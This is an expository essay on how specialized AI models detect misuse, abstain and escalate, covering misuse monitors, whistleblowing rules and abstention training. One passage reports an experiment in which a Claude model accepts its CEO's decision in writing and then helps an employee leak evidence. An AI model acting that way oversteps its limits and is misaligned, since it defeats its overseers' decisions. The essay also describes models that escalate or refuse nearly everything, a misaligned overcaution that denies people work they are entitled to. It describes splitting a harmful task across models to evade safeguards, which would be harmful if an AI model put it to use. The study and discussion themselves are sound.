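A specialized model usually receives one item at a time, with no history of the person who submitted it, so it often lacks the information that would reveal a harmful purpose.

| Model | What it receives | A harmful use | Who has the missing context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice checker | One bill and its purchase order | A manager splits up a private purchase | Purchasing staff, who can look up all his orders |
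| Face matcher | Two photographs | A stalker searches for a former partner | The search service, which has the account's history |
| Protein designer | A target and some constraints | A user wants a toxin instead of a drug | The service that hosts the model, if it knows its users |

Some inputs are harmful whatever the purpose, and a model can catch these without any history. The classifier that OpenAI released for images of child sexual abuse can work from the image alone. Paying a sanctioned firm can be illegal even if it sells only office chairs.

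When the harm in a task depends on its purpose, people can hide that purpose by dividing the work. In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (2024), Erik Jones, Anca Dragan and Jacob Steinhardt showed that someone can split a harmful project into parts, give the parts to different AI models, and get a result that none of the models would have produced alone. Making each model stricter doesn't solve this, because honest people send many of the same partial requests. An invoice model that refused every $9,000 furniture bill would block the manager's bill along with legitimate bills for furnishing an office.

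Knowing who sent a request can change its meaning. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how the AI company Anthropic later had one of its own models, Claude Sonnet 5, check everything the human participants had written for harmful biological content. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to get harmful answers. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse.

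Filtering by sender information therefore removed 95% of the flagged transcripts. It could also have hidden an attacker. Staff read only 30 of the red-teaming transcripts, and Anthropic acknowledged that before April 2026 a malicious person could probably have gotten a red-teaming job at one of its vendors.

These cases are a reason to put the check in whatever part of the pipeline has the context the model lacks. The invoice company's payment program could add up each manager's orders from each supplier over a month and require a director's approval once the total passes $10,000. This rule would catch the furniture purchase without any judgment about the manager's motives.

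Detecting misuse spread over many requests requires records of those requests, and some customers don't want their AI provider to keep any. *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026) reports on a tool for such customers that flags this kind of misuse of Claude while the conversations stay in the customer's own cloud storage.

### Biological design tools

Biological design tools are specialized models that propose or assess proteins, drug molecules and genetic sequences. Scientists use them to develop medicines and vaccines, but some could also help someone make a toxin or a more dangerous pathogen. A tool that receives only a sequence can't tell these users apart.

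In a 2026 survey commissioned by Sentinel Bio, which funds biosecurity work, the research organization Epoch AI measured how common safeguards are. Its researchers used language models to screen about 34,000 papers from three scientific databases and extract details of 1,196 AI models released since September 2024. People then reviewed the 72 most notable models and checked every entry that reported a safeguard. The survey found safeguards in 95% of the frontier language models, such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, but in only 1.4% of the other biological models.

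The published percentages imply that about 17 of those other models had some kind of safeguard. About 11 had safety training after their main training, developers removed dangerous sequences from the training data for six, and just one filtered requests or outputs while running. The survey also covers research agents that work through language models, so the number of design tools with safeguards may be lower.

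The 1.4% is probably a slight undercount, because checking the reported safeguards by hand removes false claims but doesn't find safeguards that the software missed or that the papers never mentioned. Many of the other 98.6% of these models may do nothing that needs a safeguard. It is hard to say how many, because only 3% of all the models surveyed had a documented risk assessment or a test for dangerous abilities.

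The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a US nonprofit that also works on biological risks, has proposed building safeguards such as screening into the tools. Its 2024 report *Developing Guardrails for AI Biodesign Tools* also discusses managed access, under which developers give the riskier tools only to users with a legitimate need. Screening can detect that a sequence is hazardous, but a vaccine researcher may need to work with such sequences. Managed access complements screening by establishing who the user is.

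Both work best when the developer runs the tool as a service. Universities produce most of these models, and a research group that only posts its code has no service to attach a filter to. Epoch AI found that 58% of the models came with public code for running them and 23% came with open weights, the learned numbers that let anyone run a model on their own computer. Fewer than 4% were available only through an online interface the developer controls.

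Open weights let other scientists check a model and build on it, but they also leave no one to receive an alarm. The developer doesn't see the requests and can't make users keep a safeguard switched on. Developers therefore make the main decisions before release, when they choose what to train on and whether to publish the weights. The developers of Evo 2, a large model of genetic sequences, and of the open version of ESM3, a protein model, left certain sequences from viruses and other pathogens out of their training data. Such choices can have wide effects, because about one in five models in the survey adapts an existing one, and 58 of them adapt the same family of protein models, ESM-2. But Epoch AI warns that later training can undo some safeguards, so the presence of a safeguard doesn't prove that a model is safe.

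A design also has to become a physical molecule before it can hurt anyone. Many companies that make DNA to order check the sequence and the customer, and can ask what the order is for. These checks still work when the design came from an open-weight model, but only at companies that do them.

### Claude's review of its own conversations

A chat model has more context than a protein designer because it receives the whole conversation. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, describe how Anthropic uses this to detect misuse of Claude:

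1. Claude answers the user.
2. Software adds a short instruction that asks Claude to reflect on the safety of the conversation.
3. Claude states whether the user may have asked for something harmful, what kind of harm it involves, how urgently a person should review it, whether Claude refused, and its reason in one sentence.

At a false-positive rate of 1%, Claude Fable 5 caught 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had marked as possibly harmful. It caught 94% of the conversations most in need of review. The stronger classifier is also an AI model, so these figures measure how closely the two models agree. They don't measure how much misuse both missed.

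The review takes little computation because Claude has just processed the conversation and the intermediate results are still in memory. *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！* (2026), on the Chinese news site ifeng, puts the extra computation at under 2%, whereas a separate safety model that rereads everything can take almost a quarter of a system's computing power. Every night, software groups the flags by customer, and accounts with several serious flags in one day go to Anthropic's safety team.

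Grouping flags by customer solves much of the false-alarm problem. At a 1% false-positive rate, a customer with 100 harmless conversations a day will get one flag a day on average, and if the errors are independent, the chance of ten or more is below one in a million. A customer who misuses 20 of the 100 conversations will get about 16. But the errors won't be independent, because a security company that studies attacks will set off flags all day. 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic can tell the model in advance which research a customer has permission to do, and the model then flags only what falls outside it.

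The same assessments did poorly when used to block messages immediately. They cut attackers' success rate only from 79% to 54%, because each block, unlike a silent report, showed the attackers which wording to change.

The obvious weakness is that the model reviews itself. O'Shei (2026), in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, notes that a prompt that persuades Claude to help with something harmful may also affect its judgment of the conversation. A small separate filter understands less, but the prompt hasn't already affected its judgment. O'Shei expects companies to use both, which seems right because tripwires benefit so much from independence.

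simeon_c (2026), in *Further Meditations on the “Sorry Dave-idad, I’m afraid I can’t do that” Incident*, goes further and argues that developers should keep separate classifiers for biological risks but remove the biological safeguards trained into the models themselves. The post's theory is that such training makes a model behave badly toward honest users whenever a conversation comes near a forbidden subject. It offers no measurements, though it does list experiments that could test the idea.

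### Whether a narrow model could do the same

An invoice or protein model can't answer a question about whether a conversation is safe, because it has no conversation and often can't write text. Detection also depends on model size. According to 凤凰网, the smallest of four Claude models that Anthropic tested caught about 16% of violations at a 1% false-positive rate, and the largest caught 96%. When the researchers removed all examples of fraud from the training data for self-assessment, the model still caught at least 80% of fraud cases. It apparently relied on a general understanding of how people harm each other that a protein model's task doesn't require.

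A narrow model could still supply part of the evidence of misuse. Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers* describes probes, small classifiers that reuse a model's internal calculations to look for signs of harm. Developers could attach a similar probe to a protein model. It might detect that a requested protein resembles a known toxin, but not the user's purpose. It could also miss the resemblance if the model's features leave out the relevant information, as they did in the image network that represented dogs and cats almost identically.

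In the same work, Anthropic runs a first check that takes little compute on every exchange and passes only the flagged ones to a more accurate classifier. Because a flag leads to a second check rather than a refusal, more false positives are acceptable at the first stage. A protein service could handle a probe's flags the same way. If the probe flagged 500 of 10,000 requests a day, a language model could compare each one with the user's project description and earlier requests, then send the few that remained suspicious to a biosecurity specialist.

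A specialized model can also judge purpose if its input contains enough context. Anthropic and the US National Nuclear Security Administration built a classifier that reads conversations and separates questions about reactors from attempts to learn about weapons. It was 96% accurate in testing, according to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025). That figure doesn't show how many of its alarms would be correct in use, where nearly all nuclear questions are presumably innocent. But the result suggests that the main obstacle for the invoice model is the single page it receives, not its narrow task.

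### Who should receive a report

Once part of the pipeline detects possible misuse, someone has to be told. The four main candidates are the operator, which runs the model in its business; the developer, which trained it; an independent auditor; and a public authority.

| Receiver | What it can find out | What it can do | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Who placed the order and why | Hold the payment and question the manager | It may be protecting the wrongdoer |
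| Developer | Whether other customers show the same pattern | Suspend the account or correct the model | It would receive its customer's confidential data |
| Auditor | Anything in the records it has access to | Investigate and report its findings | It is slow, and the operator usually pays it |
| Authority | Bank records and reports from other companies | Demand documents and prosecute | A mistaken report can put an innocent person under investigation |

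The operator is the natural first party to tell about the furniture bills, because a colleague can find out in five minutes where the supplier delivered the sofa, and a false alarm leads only to an awkward conversation.

Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Whistleblowing and the machine*, turn this order of preference into a formal ladder. Internal compliance is level 0, an independent auditor is level 1 and a regulator is level 2. A report follows the ladder if

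(level = 0) or (the case is urgent and level = 1 or 2)

They treat a report as legitimate whistleblowing only if it also accuses the organization that makes or deploys the system and goes through an authorized channel. The reporter must have had proper access to the information, and the claim must not contradict reliable evidence. A disclosure that breaks a duty of secrecy and doesn't meet these conditions counts as unauthorized, and the institution that handles reports can impose a sanction. A sanction would have little effect on an invoice model, so in practice it would have to fall on whoever set the model up.

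The ladder has some gaps. The text allows a case to move up if internal compliance fails to act within set limits, but the formula has no term for this, so the people or software handling the case would have to pass it on. The proposal also doesn't define "urgent". A company that adopted the ladder should define it in advance, as with a tripwire, because an attacker who can make a forged case look urgent can bypass internal review. Finally, the proposal groups the maker and the deployer of a system together, though for specialized models they are often different companies. A vendor not involved in its customer's fraud could be a useful step between the customer's compliance office and an outside auditor.

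Slavkovik and colleagues' most practical example is a very simple program, the consent tool that websites use to record whether a visitor agrees to data collection. Studies have found sites that collect the data even after the visitor has refused. The tool could report this to the company, then to an auditor if nothing changes, and finally to the user and regulators. It wouldn't have to infer anyone's purpose, because collecting data after a refusal is a violation whatever the reason. Slavkovik and colleagues concede that this is closer to auditing than to whistleblowing.

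### What developers permit

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, published in January 2026, describes how the company wants Claude to behave. It accepts that an AI model could in principle be right to report severe misconduct to outsiders without permission, after trying everything else. But Anthropic asks Claude to rule this out for now because Claude's judgment isn't yet good enough, mistakes could do great damage, and society has no arrangements for handling such reports. Claude may still object openly or decline to take part. The constitution covers Anthropic's general-access models, and the company says some of its specialized models don't fully fit it.

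OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduces the version of 29 October 2026, which expects models to use judgment when their instructions don't cover a situation, while staying faithful to human intent and oversight. Under a new section, models should also make errors and risks visible and not evade monitoring, correction or shutdown, according to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026). This supports raising an alarm with the people in charge, but contacting outsiders against their wishes would be hard to reconcile with faithfulness to their intent.

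Models don't always follow such documents. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *‘This is AI out of control’* (2026) describes an Anthropic experiment in which Claude Opus 4.5 played Atlas, an assistant on a fictional Anthropic safety team. Its instructions included "do the right thing, even when it's hard". Atlas found conflicting results in a safety test of a model the company was about to release. It told the team, then emailed a simulated version of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who replied that he had seen the evidence and would go ahead.

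Atlas replied that it respected his decision. It then tried to alert outside researchers, and when that failed, it gave the evidence to a junior employee, encouraged her to raise the matter externally and helped her leak it. Much of what persuaded her came from Atlas. Aengus Lynch, who led the research, called this "AI out of control" even if the motive was ethical, and asked who would be accountable.

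Maury Shenk, who runs another AI alignment company, told the Bureau that researchers can set up such scenarios to produce a particular outcome. That is a fair reason not to treat the experiment as a forecast, and the instruction about doing the right thing may have pushed Atlas toward the leak. The experiment still shows that a model can accept a decision in writing and then work around it. The Bureau mentions no official channel above the chief executive. Some models in Zhong and colleagues' tests cheated much less once they could flag a task for a person, so an official channel might also reduce leaks, but that would need testing.

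A model's mistakes can reach outsiders even when it isn't trying to report wrongdoing. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) includes cases in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. Anthropic says the cases it has found so far had minimal impact. An invoice model with two outputs cannot do this, because it can send a report only to an address that an engineer has connected. If a company replaces that model with an agent that has email and a web browser, its engineers have to block the other ways the agent could reach outsiders.

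### Reports to outsiders

The argument for outside reporting is strongest when the operator is the one doing wrong. If the invoice company's owners launder money through fake suppliers, an alarm to the accounts department goes to the people responsible. Slavkovik and colleagues add that AI systems process more data than people can monitor, so a system may detect a violation that no person sees. Delay can matter too. If a protein service finds strong signs that a customer is planning an attack, it makes no sense to wait for a quarterly audit.

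The most serious objection to letting a narrow model report to an authority is that it may be wrong, since it lacks the context that might explain a suspicious case. A human whistleblower who misunderstands a contract accuses one company, but a model can repeat the same error everywhere it is used. If 1,000 companies use the same invoice model and it misreads one supplier's new template, an authority could receive 1,000 reports about that supplier and mistake them for independent confirmation. An attacker could produce the same effect by sending forged invoices in a competitor's name.

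Privacy is another objection, and it is strongest when a model reports on a user. Slavkovik and colleagues discuss a smart home that detects the smell of marijuana in a teenager's room and calls the police, and a smart speaker that records people planning a terrorist attack. They treat both as possible exceptions to a duty of confidentiality like a doctor's, not as whistleblowing. They favor very strong privacy in the home and want governments to decide what such devices may report. Without clear rules, people may stop trusting even devices that never report anyone.

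The law is also unsettled. A 2019 European Union directive requires channels for reporting wrongdoing and protects people who use them from retaliation. Slavkovik and colleagues ask whether the directive also protects an engineer who builds a system that reports automatically, and who is liable if the system is wrong. If a false fraud report leads a bank to freeze a supplier's account, the supplier could try to sue the invoice company, the vendor or both. A company also doesn't need to retaliate against a model, because it can switch the reporting off.

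Where outside reporting already works, the model usually flags misuse to a company, which decides what to report to the authorities and is responsible for what it reports. 凤凰网 reports that self-assessment found more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse by a single customer, and that Anthropic then sent evidence to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) says that the company also shares findings with authorities and industry partners "where appropriate".

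That arrangement depends on the company being honest. To guard against a dishonest operator, the invoice model could report only internally but store every report in a log that managers can't edit and an outside auditor reads each quarter. The auditor can ask about the furniture and decide whether anyone else needs to know. A report could go unread by the auditor for three months, and this system doesn't catch fake suppliers whose bills the owners pay by hand.

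## Training models to abstain and escalate

A model can abstain or raise an alarm only if its developers give it a way to do so and it learns when to do it. The simplest method adds a cutoff to a finished model, while more ambitious methods change what the model learns from. Each method needs different examples, and those examples limit which mistakes it can prevent.

### A threshold added after training

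Developers usually train a classifier to minimize −log p(y | x), where p(y | x) is the probability the model gives the right answer. For a valid invoice, the loss is 0.01 if the model gives "pay" a probability of 0.99, and 0.69 if it gives 0.5. This objective doesn't include abstention, so developers add it afterwards by calibrating the model's scores on cases it hasn't seen and applying Chow's rule.

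Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, tested this on 2,000 trivia questions with Qwen3-14B, a mid-sized language model. For a confidence target τ, a right answer earned 1 − τ, a wrong one lost τ, and abstaining earned nothing. Their confidence score was the probability the model gave to "True" when they asked whether its own answer was correct. They also trained a selector, an adapted copy of the model, on 8,000 of the original model's answers, each marked right or wrong. The table averages the results for targets of 0.65 and 0.85.

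| Method | Questions answered | Wrong answers among them | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own score, uncalibrated | 71.0% | 35.7% | −0.075 |
| Model's own score, calibrated | 20.2% | 23.0% | +0.024 |
| Trained selector, calibrated | 30.9% | 14.5% | +0.042 |
| Always abstaining | 0% | None | 0 |

Without calibration, the model did worse than if it had never answered. Calibration fixed that, but at the higher target the model then answered only two of 2,000 questions. The selector did better because it ranked the answers better. When Terven and colleagues used the same 8,000 labels only to rescale the original score, the result barely changed.

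On a second set of questions, the selector scored −0.012 without recalibration. This was better than the calibrated threshold's −0.031 but worse than always abstaining. Companies should therefore recalibrate such a selector when they move it to a new kind of document.

### A selection output

Developers can also train the answers and the decision to abstain together. SelectiveNet, which Geifman and El-Yaniv introduced in 2019, is a neural network with an extra output g(x) between 0 and 1, where 1 means "answer". If ℓ(x) is the ordinary loss on an example and c is the coverage the developers want, the network minimizes

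Σ g(x) ℓ(x) / Σ g(x) + λ × max(0, c − average g)²

The first term is the average loss on the examples the network answers. The second penalizes it for answering too few. Suppose four invoices have losses of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 2. Answering them all gives an average loss of 0.575, and skipping the last reduces it to 0.1. Skipping it adds no penalty if c is 75%, but if c is 100% and λ is 32, it adds a penalty of 2, so answering all four gives a lower total loss.

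Without the penalty, the network could learn to answer only the easiest invoice. An extra output, used only in training, answers every example so that the network also learns from the ones it skips. Like any method with a coverage target, this one suits a company with a fixed number of clerks better than one that knows its costs.

### An extra class for undecidable cases

A classifier can also learn "abstain" as one of its answers if someone labels examples of it. In *Auditable Decision Models with Learned Abstention and Real-Time Steering*, Chandrasekaran (2026) trained a small language model to answer YES, NO or TBD ("to be determined"). The labels came mainly from public datasets in which people had judged whether one sentence follows from another. YES meant that the second sentence follows from the first, NO that the two conflict, and TBD that the first doesn't settle the second. For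 example, "The manager approved one new project this quarter" doesn't establish that the manager approved all new projects.

TBD was the hardest class. On 44,597 test cases, the model recognized 84% of the true YES and NO cases and 80% of the true TBD cases. It answered YES or NO to the other 2,872 TBD cases, often with fairly high confidence. It also returned TBD for 9% of the cases that had a definite answer.

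Operators can still apply a threshold to the three probabilities and change it without retraining. Setting aside the least confident 10% of cases raised the model's average F1 score, a common measure of accuracy across classes, from 0.83 to 0.86 on the rest. But Chandrasekaran's comparisons all use the same three-way model, so they don't show whether it abstains better than the obvious baseline, an ordinary YES/NO model with a threshold.

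Unlike a threshold, a learned class could let the invoice model be highly confident that a bill is undecidable because the delivery receipt is missing. But the class covers only the kinds of doubt that appear in its examples. TBD marks missing evidence, and its labels come from language exercises, so a company would need its own examples of undecidable invoices.

### Examples from outside the task

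A job application has no right label of "pay" or "do not pay". In outlier exposure, developers collect such inputs and train the model to be unsure about them. They add a second term to the ordinary loss, averaged over the outliers:

−½ × [log p(pay | x) + log p(do not pay | x)]

This term is smallest, at 0.69, when the model gives each answer a probability of 0.5. If the model is given a job application and is 99.8% sure that the company should pay it, the term is 3.1. Training the model to reduce this term lowers its confidence on such inputs, so they can fall below the threshold. This training can also reduce accuracy on altered but valid inputs, as it did in the image experiments described earlier.

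### Learning to defer to a particular expert

A model's low confidence doesn't guarantee that the next decider will do better. If a scan fits 1,400 and 7,400 equally well, a tax specialist can only guess too. In 2020 Hussein Mozannar and David Sontag published a way to train a model on both the right answers and a particular expert's answers. The model gets an extra output, "defer", and its outputs are shares s that add up to 1. If y is the right answer, the loss on an example is

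−log s(y), when the expert was wrong

−log s(y) − log s(defer), when the expert was right

Training therefore pushes the model to increase the "defer" share on the kinds of cases the specialist gets right. Suppose 85% of one kind of invoice are valid, and the specialist judges 95% of that kind correctly. The best shares are proportional to 0.85 for "pay", 0.15 for "do not pay" and 0.95 for "defer", or about 44%, 8% and 49%. "Defer" has the largest share, so the case goes to the specialist. On the ambiguous scan, the specialist is right half the time, so deferring has no advantage.

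This version ignores the cost of the specialist's time. If a review costs 10 dollars and an error costs 200, deferring saves money only when the specialist is over five percentage points more accurate than the model. The method also requires the specialist's decisions on many training invoices, and those decisions become outdated if someone else takes over the job.

### Rewards that make a wrong answer cost more than none

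Developers train many language models by reinforcement learning, which scores the model's attempts and makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The scores can include abstention. Suppose a right answer earns 1, abstaining earns 0, and a wrong answer earns −t/(1 − t), where t is the confidence the developers require. If the model is right with probability p, answering pays when

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) > 0

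Multiplying by 1 − t gives p − pt > t − pt, so answering pays only when p > t.

For the invoice model with a clerk as its fallback, the confidence threshold t is 0.95 and a wrong answer scores −19. An answer with a 93% chance of being right scores 0.93 − 0.07 × 19 = −0.40 on average, which is less than the 0 for abstaining, so the model should abstain. At 97%, the average is +0.40, so it should answer. The penalty matches the company's costs because, compared with paying a clerk $10, a right answer saves $10 and a wrong one loses $190, 19 times as much.

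*Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) uses the same rule with a penalty of λ for wrong answers, which gives a confidence threshold of λ/(1 + λ). It suggests a penalty of 100 for medical diagnosis, which requires 99% confidence, and 1 for homework help, which requires 50%. Developers can instead keep the penalty at 1 and reward abstaining, as *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) does. If abstaining earns r, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining when confidence is above (1 + r)/2, so a 95% threshold requires a reward of 0.9. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) lets a model abstain partway through its reasoning and sets the reward for abstaining to the value of the fallback. This fits Chow's rule well because a better fallback should lead to more abstention.

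### How grading teaches guessing

Ordinary right-or-wrong grading gives 0 for both a wrong answer and "I don't know", so a model, like a student taking an exam, benefits from guessing even with a 1% chance of being right. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that this is a main reason why language models still state falsehoods with confidence. They asked one model for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates.

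They examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine graded answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit. They argue that a few extra tests for false statements can't outweigh this because developers compete on the main benchmarks. They propose adding the penalty for wrong answers to those benchmarks and stating the required confidence in each question's instructions. If the instructions leave it out, either a cautious model or a bold one can score best, depending on the hidden penalty. One of their examples mistakenly pairs a 75% target with a penalty of 2. The formula gives 3, and with a penalty of 2 answering is worthwhile above 67% confidence. The argument appeared in *Nature* in May 2026 as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

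*TruthRL* (2025) supports the argument with a training experiment. Models rewarded only for correct answers soon almost stopped abstaining, while models that received 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer continued to abstain.

An ordinary classifier is less prone to this problem because its training loss already penalizes misplaced confidence. But the incentive returns when a company chooses between versions by accuracy. The two invoice models compared earlier were both 95% accurate, but one cost $1 million a day and the other $280,000.

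### Reasoning models that don't stop

Training that rewards correct reasoning seems to have made models less likely to abstain. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim et al., 2025) tested 20 language models on more than 35,000 questions that have no definite answer. One asked how much of a drug to give a dog and gave the dose per kilogram but not the dog's weight. Two models trained to reason at length abstained 24% less on average than the versions they came from, even on mathematics and science. They often expressed doubt while reasoning, then invented the missing facts and gave a firm answer. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that the reward is responsible because it favors definite answers.

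Newer work confirms the gap and suggests that training can close much of it. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth et al., 2026) found that reasoning models from six families were worse at abstaining than at answering, and generally worse at abstaining than their counterparts without reasoning training. The reasoning models typically identified the missing information in the first quarter of their reasoning but kept going. Tsvilodub and colleagues added a training reward for stopping once the model had settled whether anything was missing. This improved abstention by 14.7% on average, shortened reasoning by 44%, and left the ability to answer largely intact. However, the models were small, and the training and test questions came from the same collections, so the gain may not carry over to other kinds of questions.

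Larger models don't automatically abstain better. *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026) found that scores on AbstentionBench differed by only a few points between models with 4 billion and 32 billion parameters, and that the training signal mattered more. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 leading models as agents. They acted correctly on 80.6% of the tasks they should have carried out and abstained correctly on 59.1% of the tasks they shouldn't have. Newer Claude and Gemini models were better at abstaining than earlier versions, while newer GPT-5 and DeepSeek models were better at acting but worse at abstaining.

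### Models that learn to abstain on everything

A large penalty for errors can make a model abstain too often. Suppose the invoice model is right on 99% of clear invoices, which make up 80% of the total, and on 54% of the rest. With a penalty of 19, answering scores an average of 0.8 on clear invoices and −8.2 on unclear ones, or −1 overall. The best policy is to answer the clear invoices and abstain on the others. But abstaining more on every invoice raises the average score fastest, and a model that almost never answers has little chance to learn that answering clear invoices scores better than abstaining.

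Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient and the KL Anchor*, prove that training can drive a model to stop answering when answering every question earns a negative reward on average and the same parameters control abstention on easy and hard questions. They also show that the usual penalty for moving far from the original model can fail to prevent this, because its influence weakens along with the reward's as the model stops answering. The average reward rises from a negative number toward zero during this collapse, so the training curve looks like progress.

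They reproduced the collapse in a model with 1.5 billion parameters. On 500 questions it could answer, its median probability of answering fell from 1 to below 0.01 within ten training steps. When they forced it to answer, it was still right 94 to 97% of the time. In a control run without the reward signal from the hard questions, the model kept answering. A larger model also collapsed and recovered only after more than 6,000 steps.

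A common training method can also cancel the effect of the penalty size developers chose for wrong answers. It samples a group of responses to each question and rescales their rewards. Once the model abstains so often that a group contains at most one answer, a wrong answer counts the same whether the penalty was 1 or 19. For a penalty of 19, the effective confidence threshold for answering then falls from 95% to 50%.

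Che and colleagues recommend making the model answer every question in training and report a confidence c, and applying the threshold only in use. With Y = 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, they reward

α × Y + 1 − (Y − c)²

The last part is highest on average when c equals the true chance of being right. Used alone, it would reward a model for deliberately answering wrong. A model that is right 30% of the time and reports 0.3 scores 0.79 on average, while one that is always wrong and reports 0 scores 1. With α = 2, the first model scores 1.39 on average and the second still scores 1. In the small model, this training raised the share of questions answered from 47% to about 80% and accuracy from 43% to 69%.

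The training questions were chosen so that answering everything would lose, so the experiments don't show how common the collapse is. The three-way reward in *TruthRL* worked with a penalty of 1, but *KARL* (2026) describes an "abstention trap" at the same penalty when a model starts out getting most questions wrong. *TIAR* (2026) proposes a reward for abstaining that rises from −1 on questions the model always gets right to 1 on those it always gets wrong. This pushes harder toward the right choice, but the break-even point stays at a 50% chance of being right, so a company that needs 95% would still have to change the scale.

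Terven and colleagues also tried four versions of reinforcement learning. Only one scored above zero on average, and which versions scored higher changed from one training run to another. Each run used only 504 questions, so reinforcement learning might do better with more. On current evidence, a separate confidence score with a threshold is the safer choice for a specialized model.

### When language models choose to escalate

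In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) measured how language models without special training decide whether to escalate to a human. They gave eight models real records of hotel bookings, loan applications, Wikipedia comments and film ratings, and asked them to predict the outcome, such as whether a lender approved a loan. Each model then chose between acting on its prediction and escalating. The prompt usually included an accuracy signal, for instance that lenders had approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700.

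All eight models escalated less as the stated accuracy rose, but the threshold at which they escalated half the time varied widely. For GPT-5-mini, it was 53% accuracy. For Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B, the fitted threshold was above 100%, meaning that they would escalate most cases even if their predictions were always right. Model size and family didn't predict the threshold. GPT-5-nano, a smaller model in the same family as GPT-5-mini, had a threshold of 91%. On a fifth dataset, of moral dilemmas about self-driving cars, the models tested escalated at least two-thirds of the cases.

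The researchers then removed the signal and inferred each model's estimate of its own accuracy from how often it escalated. Models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition. GPT-5-mini's inferred estimate averaged 80%, close to its actual accuracy of 78%, but it was up to 38 points too low on some loans and up to 27 points too high on some comments. These estimates are indirect because they assume that a model responds to its own estimate of its accuracy the same way it responds to a stated one.

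Next, the researchers told two models that an error was four times as bad as an escalation, so a model should escalate when its chance of being right is below 75%. The table shows how often each model made the better choice by this rule.

| Prompt | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy signal only | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| With the costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| With more reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
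| With both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Finally, they fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples of reading the accuracy from the prompt, multiplying the error rate by the cost ratio, and escalating if the result was above 1. The examples covered three datasets and six cost ratios from 2 to 50. The model made the right choice 100% of the time, including on the film ratings, which were not in its training examples. When the costs were reworded in dollars, it made one error, in a case where the two choices cost the same.

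Without the accuracy signal, the score fell to about 84%. The model still did the arithmetic correctly, but it made up an accuracy, typically between 75 and 85%. Even the 84% overstates how well the model did, because at very low or high cost ratios, any accuracy in that range leads to the same choice, which is usually right. At a ratio of 4, where the exact accuracy matters, the model was right only 48 to 68% of the time.

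The fine-tuning taught the model to use a known accuracy but not to estimate its own. At the invoice company, an error costs 20 times as much as a review. With an assumed accuracy of 80%, the expected cost of not escalating is 20 × 0.2 = 4 times the cost of a review, so the model escalates every invoice, which costs a million dollars a day in clerks' time. A model without an accuracy signal needs one, such as a calibrated score or a record of how often it has been right on similar invoices. One line of code can then compare that number with the threshold. The fine-tuning is more useful for an agent that receives its costs and evidence as text.

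### Losing the behavior in later training

Training a model for something else can weaken its abstention. Kirichenko and colleagues tested Tülu 3, a family of open models, after successive stages of training. The first two stages improved abstention on most kinds of questions, though not on those with missing context. The last stage, which rewarded verifiably correct answers, reduced it again.

Many specialized models start as general ones, and a company can easily weaken a model's ability to abstain when it fine-tunes the model for its own work. If it trains a language model on 50,000 invoices labeled "pay" or "do not pay", none of those examples shows the model abstaining. The company can include undecidable invoices in every later round of training, along with difficult ones that the model should answer, so that it doesn't learn to abstain whenever a page looks unusual. Tsvilodub and colleagues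 used about 60% unanswerable and 40% answerable questions. If the company keeps the abstention threshold outside the model, retraining won't change the threshold, but it will change the scores the threshold applies to, so the company must recalibrate them each time.

### Why alarms are harder to train

Abstention has plenty of training data because every wrong answer is an example of when the model should have abstained. An invoice model that answers 100,000 invoices a day with 95% accuracy makes 5,000 mistakes a day. Alarms have far fewer examples, since the same invoices contain only about 10 frauds. A model that never raises an alarm is therefore making the right choice on about 99.99% of the invoices. Developers also often train on small batches, and a random batch of 64 invoices has only a 0.6% chance of containing a fraud.

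Training a model with rewards raises the problem that Che and colleagues describe. Suppose catching a fraud saves 20,000 dollars and each alarm costs 10 dollars to review. If the model starts by raising alarms on a random 1% of invoices and catches one fraud every ten days, it saves about 2,000 dollars a day, but the reviews cost 10,000. Its alarms lose money on average, so it may first learn to stop raising them.

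Developers can make frauds more common in the training data, but they then have to correct the model's probabilities. If half the training examples are frauds, a score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1. If only one in 10,000 invoices is fraudulent when the model is in use, the same evidence gives odds of about 9 to 10,000, or a probability of 0.09%. Without the correction, the fraud team would expect nine in ten alarms with that score to be real. The corrected probability still justifies a review, because the expected loss is $18 (0.0009 × $20,000).

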